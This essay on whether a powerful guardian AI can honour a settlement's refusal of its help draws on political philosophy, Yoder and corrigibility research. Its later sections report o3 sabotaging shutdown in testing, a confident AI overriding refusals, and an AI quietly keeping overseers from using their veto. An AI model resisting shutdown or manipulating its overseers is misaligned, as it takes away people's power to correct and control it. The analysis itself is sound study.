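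Settlers would also object to a boundary that kept everyone out. A settler may want her sister to visit, or a trader to come every spring. A total ban makes sense on North Sentinel, where any visitor may carry an infection that would be fatal to the islanders. But if the guardian decides who may enter a settlement, it is exercising the jurisdiction the settlers refused. The settlers should decide that themselves, and the guardian should stop only the people they haven't invited.

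### A boundary that also has to keep things in

Isolated peoples are dangerous only to people near them. Some raid nearby villages, and clashes on Mashco Piro land in Peru have killed loggers as well as Indigenous people. Because people who stay away are safe, India can guard North Sentinel by watching the surrounding sea, without needing to know what the islanders are making.

A guardian could treat the settlement in the same way only if the settlers had nothing that could cause a catastrophe outside. If they could build an engineered virus, stopping boats would not be enough. A settler could carry the virus out without feeling ill, so the guardian would have to examine or quarantine everyone who left, or look inside the settlement. The boundary would then restrain the people who had refused the guardian, and they would experience it as something like imprisonment.

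This gives the settlers a reason to accept the short list of banned machines. If some check confirmed that those machines were gone, the guardian could spend nearly all its time watching for outside threats.

### When the guardian sees an epidemic coming

Suppose a deadly strain of influenza is spreading, and the guardian expects it to reach the settlement in three weeks. The settlers have refused medical help and monitoring but have said nothing about warnings.

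The guardian should start with measures outside the settlement. Feather's list of what outsiders owe isolated peoples includes better public health in the surrounding areas and emergency medical help in case those peoples initiate contact. The guardian could vaccinate the neighbouring towns, test travellers before they reach the gate and keep a clinic ready beyond it. These measures respect the settlers' refusal and might stop the epidemic.

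If it doesn't, the guardian has to decide whether to speak. For an isolated people this can be a terrible choice, because the messenger may bring the disease. After Chau's death, researchers argued against retrieving his body because of the risk to the islanders, though one also worried that the body might spread pathogens if left there. A radio message can't infect the settlers, so telling them is less risky.

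People who refuse contact have reason to distrust offers. Bina Matis remembered how his people's isolation ended. A plane dropped machetes, axes and blankets on the village, and officials later came up the trail and left knives and pans. The Matis went down to the officials' camp, caught pneumonia, and many died. They could have left any one gift on the ground, but together the gifts were a way of wearing down their refusal. A guardian that sent the settlers a kind offer every week would be using the same method.

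A single warning is different if the settlers can ignore it and nothing changes for them. The guardian should state the danger, what would reduce it and where the clinic is, without asking for a reply or bringing up sensors again. Like the briefing about leaving, the warning should be a standard text written by other people. The guardian should rely only on what it has seen outside. If it knew about the influenza from hearing a child cough in a settler's kitchen, it would already have broken the opt-out, even if the warning was useful.

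An offer of help that meets these conditions doesn't break the opt-out, because the settlers refused treatment and surveillance but didn't refuse news. The reason to send it is the same as the reason to rescue people who have never clearly refused rescue. If a settler died of influenza because the guardian was too scrupulous to mention it, she wouldn't think her wishes had been respected.

Some settlers might refuse even warnings. They may think a stream of alarming messages would keep them dependent on the guardian, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. The guardian would do best to ask them before they leave which dangers they want to hear about and how. They might choose a locked box at the gate, where the guardian leaves warnings for them to read when they like. If they say they want no warnings at all, the guardian should send none and put its effort into the towns along the road.

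## Who may refuse for whom: individuals, communities and children

When the settlers ask the guardian to send no warnings, their request covers everyone living there, including people who voted against it and babies who couldn't vote. The guardian could instead listen only to individuals, or ask what humanity as a whole would want it to do about such places. In 2004, two and a half years after he dropped the Sysop scenario, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence should start with humanity as a whole.

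### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everybody at once. A superintelligence would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where it couldn't predict them.

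Yudkowsky named three things that should make such a prediction count for less. *Spread* is uncertainty about what the person would want, *muddle* is contradiction among her wishes, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is today. The strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about, which would favour people who say no. But before he finished the essay, he decided that these rules might not belong in the starting design.

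Even with them, 5,000 settlers would be too few to prevail, however strongly they felt. They would get their opt-out only if most other people, on reflection, wanted such groups to have one. That may be plausible, since many people who would never join a monastery are glad that monasteries exist.

### Why Yudkowsky started with everyone

The AI could instead work out each person's volition separately and give her what she would want. Yudkowsky thought people might end up with this arrangement, but he didn't want programmers to start with it. Humanity could collectively decide to give each person control of her own life. If everyone had that control from the start, nobody would have authority to change the rules for how people's separate domains interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

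If everyone has a veto, any reform needs unanimity. Suppose each of the 5,000 settlers independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a sensible change. The chance that they all agree is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7%. Among billions of people, it is practically zero.

To give every individual a say, programmers must also decide who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. The programmers would still be partly making that decision, because chimpanzees would have no vote on it.

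Infants troubled Yudkowsky most. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, but her genes and her parents push her that way. An AI that faithfully extended her present mind might turn her into something enormously capable that had never been a person in any sense her parents would recognise. He expected most people to want to prevent this, even if it meant overruling the infant, though he allowed that a later civilisation might side with her.

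He knew that starting with everyone could go badly for people who want to be left alone. He wrote that he might turn out to be one of the 5% of humanity whose considered views were purely libertarian, and might have thrown away his one chance to free everybody. He accepted that risk ("The hell with it") because even that outcome would be better than being dead. He also saw a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he refused to rule this out in the design.

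Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky printed in the essay, objected that CEV could coerce people. He said libertarians wanted power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that building libertarianism into the machine would impose it on humankind. He admitted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design something that allowed coercion. But he wasn't sure it was, and he preferred a starting point that people could change.

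In his reply, he treats leaving people alone as one more thing to impose on everybody. That is somewhat persuasive if the people left alone might torture minds they create. But when the settlers ask only not to be governed, granting the request just takes away other people's power to govern them.

The collective start is also harder to reverse than Yudkowsky suggests. Once the 80% have disenfranchised the 20%, the 20% can't vote to reverse the decision. He even guessed that humanity's first decision might include a bill of rights that bound every later generation, even if they changed their minds. Humanity acting together could set individuals free, but a majority that enjoys ruling a minority has little reason to do so. Yudkowsky hoped that people who knew more would be kinder, but conceded that this hope rested on intuition.

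### An escape hatch for humanity

Yudkowsky thought CEV included a way out. If people's extrapolated wishes opposed the arrangement, the system would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down in an orderly way. It would act on objections before anyone raised them: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

Only humanity as a whole can use this exit. If Gordon Worley still preferred a risky freedom to the Sysop's protection however far his wishes were extrapolated, but most of humanity disagreed, the system would keep running and he would keep living under it. He would be free to criticize it. Yudkowsky held that CEV would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to agree with it.

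The same mechanism can overrule what people say now, because the horror a person's future self would feel may outweigh her present decision. If a settler of 30 refuses an eye operation, for example, the guardian might overrule her because it predicts that at 50, nearly blind, she will wish it had insisted. Yudkowsky expected such overruling to fade as people became wiser, until their direct votes could decide.

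Yudkowsky thought that between humans, her refusal should settle the matter. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be carrying out Fred's real will, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering for other people's good. He thought a genie needed different precautions, and that one that warned Fred his wish was dangerous, then granted it because he insisted, would be little better than a murderer.

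But the genie does something to Fred, whereas the settler is asking the guardian to do nothing, so she is much more like the friend who has heard the argument and disagrees. Predicting her regret may not help either. She might regret going blind and also resent a forced operation for the rest of her life, which Yudkowsky would call muddle, or she might make her peace with whichever life she got. A forecast is most useful when she has a fact wrong, as Fred did about the boxes. The guardian can then correct her and ask again.

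Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system started for good and either approve it or switch the system off. The judge could not steer the system, and would be another stranger deciding on the settlers' behalf. A squeamish judge might also reject a good future, because any distant future would probably contain something horrifying to a person of today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800.

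### Letting communities decide

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a plan that gives communities much more freedom. He asked readers to suppose that anyone could create a world by imagining it, and that everyone in that world could leave by imagining another. A world would last only if its members could find none they liked better. Real people can found communities instead. In Nozick's "framework for utopia", a minimal state protects everyone's rights, and each community may be as strict as it likes with people who have chosen to join it. Unlike his independents, these communities leave the enforcement of rights to a common protector.

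The framework depends on people knowing that they can leave, and Nozick saw that some communities would want to keep their members from knowing this. He thought children posed a harder problem, which he did not solve. They must somehow learn what other lives are possible, but their parents may think it vital that they don't.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies even more heavily on leaving. *The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) explains that groups get no special rights under this principle, but they may run themselves illiberally, and members who object can leave. According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas thinks that a state that stopped a group from keeping its women at home would force believers to act against their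 consciences, while the women are not forced to act against theirs as long as they are free to leave. Kukathas describes an archipelago of overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them, which leaves no place for a guardian.

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals some uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to form a colony. Conservative Christians start one, and people on diets start another where nobody may leave doughnuts lying about. A central government called UniGov stops the colonies from attacking one another, limits pollution that crosses borders and keeps out broadcasts that a colony doesn't want.

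UniGov's most important job is to protect children. A child who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another colony. UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Whatever else their parents teach them, all children must take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other colonies and explains how to reach them. A colony can therefore limit what its adults hear from outside, but it can't keep its children from learning about other colonies. For example, people who moved to an island to avoid television must still let the representative tell their children which colonies have it.

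If a colony tries to keep the girl from the embassy, UniGov burns its city and salts its fields. A guardian could instead walk her to the gate, which would avoid harming her little brother.

Alexander himself doubts that exit rights achieve much. Americans can move to any of fifty states, and some can move to Canada, but hardly anyone moves for political reasons, because moving would mean leaving their houses, friends, families and jobs. A guardian therefore can't infer from a low number of departures that the people who stay are content.

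### The people who can't leave

Susan Moller Okin objects in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. In groups that restrict women, girls tend to get less schooling, marry younger and grow up believing that a good woman obeys. The right to leave is of very little use to a seventeen-year-old who has a baby, can barely read and has never handled money. Kukathas later acknowledged in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) that a right of exit depends on the group, the society outside and the status of the person leaving.

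The political philosopher Brian Barry asked which losses a group may impose on members who leave. An excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, and her old friends may stop inviting her to dinner. A government can't remedy either loss, but it can act if she also loses her job or her savings. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by two expelled Hutterites for a share of their colony's common property, so they received nothing for their years of work.

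Norton warns that without effective exit or regulation, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". State intervention also has dangers. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) argues that intervention and exit rights both often fail minority women and girls. In April 2008, Texas officials removed more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch after reports of abuse. The next month, the state's Supreme Court held that the officials had not justified taking all of them, and most went home. Some of the girls had been in danger, though, and a jury later convicted the sect's leader of sexually assaulting two of them.

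Outsiders can also mistake a choice for oppression. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them. Many French feminists saw this only as subordination. A guardian that assumed every such girl was coerced would override her own choice in trying to protect her freedom.

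### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three fathers from Amish churches who took their children out of school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The fathers believed high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. A county court fined each father $5.

The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed to the long history of the Amish as a self-sufficient people, and to the practical training their children got at home in place of one or two more years of school. He added that Henry Thoreau would not have qualified, because he withdrew from society for philosophical rather than religious reasons. The settlers might not qualify either, but a guardian has no good reason to copy this rule, since a sincere refusal can matter just as much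 to someone without a religion.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had treated the case as a dispute between the parents and the state. Frieda Yoder was the only child who had testified, and she said she had left school because of her own religion, so Douglas agreed with the result for her father. He wanted new hearings for the other two families because nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that it was the child's future that the decision put at risk. Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents without claiming that they were defying their children's wishes, and he left open what should happen if they were.

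The justices also disagreed about how many young Amish leave. Burger found no specific evidence that members were leaving. Douglas cited a defection rate of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. If Douglas's figures are roughly right, many people were able to leave, but many children also needed an education for a life their parents were not preparing them for.

Justice Byron White took children's need for education seriously. He voted for the Amish fathers because eight years of school had taught their children the basics, and said it would be "a very different case" if the Amish had refused all schooling. Asking children what they want, as Douglas proposed, is necessary. But Frieda Yoder gave her answer at her own father's trial, and a girl who has never heard of oceanography won't say she wants to study it. Children also need enough education to change their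 answer later, and only White's approach provides for that.

### The settlers' fourth request

The settlers asked the guardian to have no authority over their children. Taken literally, this would leave a twelve-year-old with nobody outside the settlement to turn to if her parents beat her, and an eighteen-year-old with no help if they locked her in. The guardian should refuse the request in that form. It could still leave nearly all of her upbringing to her parents, as long as she can choose another life when she grows up. In a 1980 essay that discussed Amish schooling, the philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a child's right to an open future.

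An open gate wouldn't be enough, because a girl also has to know what is outside, read well enough to find her way and speak a language that people there understand. She must be able to ask for help without her parents' permission, and she needs somewhere to live once she leaves. Someone other than her parents has to check that she has all of these, because parents who imprison a daughter won't report themselves.

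That means inspecting a place that has refused monitoring. White raised the same difficulty when he wrote that exempting the Amish would involve "close and perhaps repeated scrutiny" of their religious practices. The guardian could keep the scrutiny limited. Suppose the settlement has 800 children aged 10 to 17, and an inspector talks to each of them alone for twenty minutes twice a year. That would take about 530 hours, less than a third of one person's working year, and require no sensors in homes. The interviews would miss some things, such as a toddler's bruises or a well-coached lie. More visits would catch more of these problems but would also be more intrusive.

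The inspector and the teacher of the class about life outside should both be human. A guardian that can out-argue debating champions could probably talk most fourteen-year-olds into leaving, and the settlement would then be empty within a generation. Burger feared that even two years of ordinary high school would largely determine a child's religious future. Alexander's class always lists UniGov's own capital first, which might sway some children. It would be fairer for settlers and former settlers to write the course together, including some who regretted leaving.

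It is harder to justify letting a community refuse medical care for its children. Norton would allow intervention when a group refuses treatment for children who can't make an informed choice, and says the state should be able to "exit the child" if parents fall below a minimum standard of care. Burger also accepted limits on parents whose decisions endanger a child's health. So a visiting nurse should be able to treat a child with a deadly but curable infection, even if the parents object. But she shouldn't impose every treatment that might add a year to the child's life, because the guardian would soon be raising the children itself.

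Some parents will say that even this much replaces their values with the guardian's. But nobody can respect a baby's wishes by leaving her alone, because somebody will shape what she comes to want. Her parents have the best claim to do most of that shaping, provided they don't make it impossible for her to choose differently later.

### Dissenters, grandchildren and people who come back

The guardian should let a community refuse something on its members' behalf only if the guardian can't offer it to them one at a time. Suppose the adults vote 60% to 40% to refuse the guardian's hospital. The guardian should still treat anyone who comes to the gate, because the losing 40% haven't refused treatment and it can treat one person without treating her neighbour. But it should let the community refuse a camera in the main square, because the camera can't film only the people who want it.

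Neighbours may still punish a woman for using the hospital. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes white residents who all shun one family and any white person who won't join in. Each resident is only exercising freedom of association, but the family can't escape the group's power. In the settlement, a boycott like this could leave the woman without food. The guardian could sell her bread, although it can't make her neighbours talk to her.

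Kukathas would say that she can leave. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but think his theory doesn't protect it adequately. The woman's case supports them, since she may have to give up her home to follow her conscience, while her neighbours can follow theirs without moving. If she leaves, the guardian could give her the housing, income and training that any newcomer gets. This would make up for some of the property she leaves behind without taking anything from the settlement. If the guardian offered her a mansion, it would be bribing everyone still in the settlement to leave.

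After about a century, nobody who signed the original letter will be alive. Being born in the settlement isn't a refusal of the guardian, so each generation has to decide for itself. The settlers could adapt the Amish practice of adult baptism, in which young people voluntarily take on the church's obligations in late adolescence. The settlement could require everyone to choose at 18. A year outside beforehand would make the choice better informed.

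The year is only a trial if they can come back from it. Alexander's colonies choose whom to admit, while the capital has to take anyone who asks. The guardian should follow the capital's rule in its own territory, so that a settler who returns after thirty years gets its protection again without having to apologise. The settlement has a stronger claim than the guardian to choose whom it admits, but if it barred everyone who had ever lived elsewhere, an eighteen-year-old who left to see the world would have to give up seeing her mother.

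The guardian could allow the opt-out only if people who grew up in the settlement may leave and return without penalty until they are, say, 25. After that, the settlement could decide whom to readmit. Some founders would find this condition intolerable, as they would the inspector and the nurse. They could avoid all three by founding a settlement for adults only.

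## Designing an AI that complies with a refusal

Suppose the settlers have founded a settlement for adults only, and after a year's thought they still refuse the guardian's medicine and sensors. Somebody has to build a guardian that will comply. The builders could make it treat a settler's refusal as evidence about what is good for her, or as a limit on what it may do to her. If the guardian is sure that she is wrong, it could override her refusal under the first design but not under the second.

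### Refusal as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when an AI has a reason to let a human stop it. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't certain what that is. It can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action is an operation on a settler. The guardian thinks there is a 70% chance that the operation would be good for her, which we can score as +10, and a 30% chance that it would be bad, which we can score as −20. If it operates without asking, the expected value is

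0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the guardian asks and she always knows best, only the good operations go ahead, and asking is worth 7. But suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*,

which is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The guardian should ask her even if she is only slightly more reliable than a coin.

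If the guardian's confidence rises to 99%, operating without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so asking is better only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. At 99.99% confidence, she would have to err less than about 0.02% of the time. Her judgement has not changed, but the guardian no longer gains by deferring to it. This example simplifies by using a single error rate, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

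With the same numbers, suppose she errs 10% of the time. If the guardian began 70% confident, her "no" lowers its confidence to about 21%, and it leaves her alone. If it began 99% confident, her "no" lowers its confidence only to about 92%. The operation still has an expected value of 7.5, so the guardian operates even though it has taken her refusal into account.

A wiser guardian would therefore tend to stop deferring, though this depends on what it is wise about. In the game, the robot defers because it is uncertain what the person wants. A guardian might know everything about kidneys without knowing how much a settler minds being touched by a machine, but after watching her for thirty years, it would probably know that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's answer is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had others, it might disable the switch,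 learn what it needed and then decide for itself. They also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, and a superintelligence might see the settlers in much the same way as the toddler.

The builders could keep the guardian artificially unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The builders could instead have the guardian count overruling someone as a harm. In the example, a guardian that was still 92% confident after the settler's refusal would leave her alone if it scored a forced operation as more than 7.5 points worse than a welcome one. This is sensible because people do hate being forced, but the guardian would still override her refusal whenever the benefit was large enough. It would also have a reason to change her so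 that she objected less to being forced. The forum essay *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes an AI that maximises how free people feel, and acknowledges that such an AI might resort to drugs or brain implants.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defends some disobedience. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot's model of them is correct, the second robot does better. In the long run, its advantage is largest with the people who make the most mistakes, though it learns more slowly from them.

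But when a robot's model of a person leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Suppose the guardian judges medical visits only by health and comfort, and on each it scores no visits a year as −1, one visit as 0 and two visits as 1. However it weighs health against comfort, one visit is never the single best choice. A settler who wants exactly one visit, because she values her health and her privacy, could ask every year and never get it, because the guardian would conclude that she kept making the same mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models of people are still unreliable.

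Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the error is in the AI's own goals. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a plus or minus sign wrong. In half of those cases, the AI pursues an outcome worth −50 to the human, which it counts as a large gain. She loses an average of 2.5 points this way and can win at most 2, so she would do better not to play. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty AI assigns a higher value to continuing. If the programmers hard-wire it to obey the order, she can expect to gain 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the situations in which the order works.

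According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and her colleagues considered this behaviour a feature, while Carey considered it a bug. For an opt-out, it is a bug even when the guardian is right. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this kind will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. A guarantee with that condition would not give the settlers the right they want, which is to refuse even when refusing is a mistake.

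### Refusal as a limit

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick distinguished goals from *side constraints*, which limit what someone may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose the guardian could prevent ten break-ins by searching one settler's house against her will. If its goal is to minimize intrusions, it searches the house. If her refusal is a side constraint, it stays out, even if it is 99.99% sure that she would be better off with the search, and has to prevent the break-ins some other way or let them happen. Nozick left open whether such constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe. The short list of banned machines would be such an exception, with the advantage that the settlers would know about it beforehand.

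To program a side constraint, somebody has to define what the guardian must stay out of. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that game theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of boundaries. Later in the series, he recommends defining boundaries by the flow of information, because an observer can often see where information passes but has to infer what people want. One mathematical tool for this is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A settler's blanket might consist of her skin, her senses and her movements. Speech reaches her through her senses, but an electrode in her brain would bypass the blanket.

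This definition would not protect her from a very persuasive guardian, because she would hear its words just as she hears anyone else's. Critch's comparison with an electrician helps more. An electrician may rewire a house because the owner asked him to, but he may not rig her thermostat to email her mother, even if the emails are about tools of his trade, such as wire cutters. The agreed scope of the job limits his methods as well as the result.

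David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", wants to use boundaries in a plan for safe AI that has received about £50 million from the British government. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), he says he hopes to express bans on harming people and disrespecting their autonomy mathematically. In a post quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he imagined a "night watchman" that could credibly threaten force but would perhaps do nothing except defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. He conjectures that humanity would very probably survive if an AI kept every danger on a certain list close to zero, and that the list could be short and clear enough for people to understand, but nobody has written it yet.

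A night-watchman AI would suit the settlers because it would never offer them medicine they'd have to refuse. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple thinks such an AI could stop people dying from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer happens inside a person's boundary. But he has also considered having an AI minimise the number of boundary violations. That would be a goal rather than a side constraint, so it could justify searching a settler's house to prevent more violations elsewhere.

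### What the builders would have to specify

The builders would have to decide where the borders are. A person's skin is a fairly clear border, but a commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue asks when a baby gets a boundary of its own. The commenter also notes that the boundaries of property and towns depend on law and custom. The guardian can't determine from measurements of information flow whether the stream beside the settlement belongs to the settlers.

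They would also have to decide which effects may cross a border. The commenter asks how much of a toxin one person may put into another, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. People also need a way to open their own boundaries. Lakin and davidad give the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. If the guardian could not recognise her consent, it would block the operation. Dalrymple hopes that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" will supply the rules for this, but said in 2024 that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

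The AI also needs rules for conflicts between people. If one settler won't let the guardian touch her wood stove and the smoke gives her neighbour asthma attacks, both have a claim not to be interfered with. Knowing where their boundaries are doesn't settle whose claim should take priority. Respecting an aggressor's boundaries is also difficult. The night watchman could put a shield between an attacker and his victim, but without a shield it would have to grab the attacker's arm, which would cross his boundary.

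A guardian would also affect everyone, however careful it was. If it built a power station upstream, the settlers' river would get warmer, and if it bought grain for a city, the price of their bread might rise. Human neighbours affect each other in these ways too but can rarely trace the effects, whereas a guardian might know exactly whose bread would cost more. It could do nothing if it had to avoid every effect on people who refused it.

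Allowing only actions with negligible risks doesn't solve the problem, because the risks add up over many actions. Suppose a guardian takes a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously harming somebody who has refused it. It would have about a 31% chance of harming at least one such person within a year. The builders therefore have to choose a rate above zero at which such accidents may happen.

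Inaction can harm people too. Suppose the guardian runs a dam above the settlement and heavy rain falls. If it opens the gates, it floods the settlers' lower fields, and if it keeps them shut, the dam may burst. Leaving the gates as they are isn't neutral, because the guardian set them that way. A rule against interfering can keep the guardian out of the settlers' houses, but it doesn't determine how the guardian should run the dam. The guardian also needs a duty to take ordinary care with the things it already controls, for the sake of everyone they affect, including people who have refused it.

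### Developers' rules for current models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines both designs. If someone wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally to err on the side of autonomy. It also sets a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to make biological weapons. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, because they restrict what Claude does without requiring it to stop others from doing the same things. Anthropic notes that Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by declining to act. Declining works for an assistant people can do without, but not for the guardian at the dam.

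OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, takes a similar view of paternalism. A model may express concern about a risky choice that affects only the user, but it should respect the user's decision. In 2025, OpenAI added a rule, much like Critch's electrician example, that long autonomous tasks need an agreed scope covering which smaller goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask.

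Both companies wrote their rules on autonomy mainly for people who have chosen to use a model. The settlers refuse to be users at all, so a promise to respect users' choices doesn't clearly cover them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) come closer to the settlers' concern by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". If the guardian reminds a settler not to drink, that is consented guidance when she asked for the reminders and imposition when the guardian decided on its own that she ought to want them. Some of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper isn't company policy.

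A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In 2025, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before o3 finished them. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A guardian that ignored 7% of refusals would ignore 350 of the 5,000 settlers' refusals.

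### Obedience to overseers

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to replace such instructions with a mathematical guarantee. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi would give the AI five separate goals, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. He weights the goals so that the AI can never gain enough on the lower ones to make up for acting without approval.

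For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Under Nayebi's scoring, the AI loses 20 points if it acts without approval instead of waiting. By acting, it could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for its task, or 19 in all. It can't gain any for keeping the switch working, because waiting already earns the full score for that. The AI therefore waits no matter how sure it is of its plan, unlike the robot in the off-switch game.

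The guarantee is limited because the AI has to learn what counts as truthful or irreversible, and the chance of a violation grows with its errors. Nayebi measures irreversible effects by comparing each action with doing nothing, which he assumes leaves the world unchanged. That assumption is false when, for example, a dam is filling in heavy rain. He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an AI can obey people and make them worse off, or disobey them and make them better off.

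For the settlers, the most important question is whom the AI obeys. In Nayebi's model, one human approves or rejects the AI's plans. If that human is an official in a distant capital who approves sensors in every kitchen, a perfectly corrigible guardian will install them even if the settlers object. Giving the guardian's overseers an off switch doesn't let the settlers opt out.

Giving every subject an off switch for the whole system would be worse. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it each year, they would shut down everyone's protection about 8,000 times a year. A settler's refusal should stop what the guardian does to her without stopping it for everyone else.

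The builders must also decide whether the overseers can cancel her opt-out. If they can, it lasts only as long as they allow. One solution is to let the overseers shut the guardian down at any time but limit what they can order it to do. They could send it into the settlement only to enforce the ban on a short list of machines.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a benevolent AI may have a reason to work around such controls. If it is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected, it gains by making sure that nobody ever uses their veto, even though the veto still formally exists. It doesn't have to hurt many people to do this. Suppose ten overseers can stop a guardian that cares about the total welfare of eight billion people. Even if it ruined the lives of all ten to control them, total welfare would fall by only about one part in 800 million.

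Clark admits that researchers disagree about how common such AIs would be. His argument also fails for an AI that expects to make mistakes and wants people to catch them. But it does show why a written opt-out procedure isn't enough. The guardian could keep a refusal form in every post office and quietly arrange for nobody to fill one in. An opt-out that nobody has used for fifty years may no longer work, like a fire alarm that is never tested. To test this, a few volunteers could opt out for a month each year while people outside the guardian's control check what happens.

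### The steps of an opt-out

For an opt-out to work, somebody has to receive the refusal and check that the person is entitled to make it. The AI then has to withdraw, prove that it has withdrawn, and let the person return if she changes her mind.

The guardian shouldn't receive refusals itself, because it could lose or delay them. Carey wanted AI systems to have a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify completely and that would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong. The AI should also have no incentive to remove it. An opt-out could use a similar module. A human office would enter the settler's name and the functions she refuses, and the module would block those functions at her address regardless of the guardian's opinion of her choice.

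The office should check only whether the refusal is hers to make. It has to confirm that she sent it, because a burglar might forge one to get rid of the guardian's protection. It also has to check that she is refusing for herself and isn't asking for an exemption from the ban on the most dangerous machines. If it also asked whether refusing was good for her, it would be treating her refusal as evidence again.

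To stop monitoring a household, the guardian must do more than remove its sensors, because it could still work out a good deal from electricity use, rubbish and the neighbours' gossip. After fifty years of watching a settler, it might also predict what she does in her kitchen without looking. It should therefore delete its recordings and its model of her, and stop trying to work out her private life from what it can see outside. It should withdraw its services more slowly, because switching off a hospital on the day it received the letter would kill some of the patients.

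### Proving that the guardian has gone

Some kinds of withdrawal are fairly easy to check. A settler will usually notice whether the guardian still treats her illnesses. She can test whether it has lifted a ban by doing what it used to prevent, and she can see whether it lets the settlement's court make the final decisions. It is much harder for her to check whether monitoring has stopped, because she can't tell a well-hidden sensor from no sensor.

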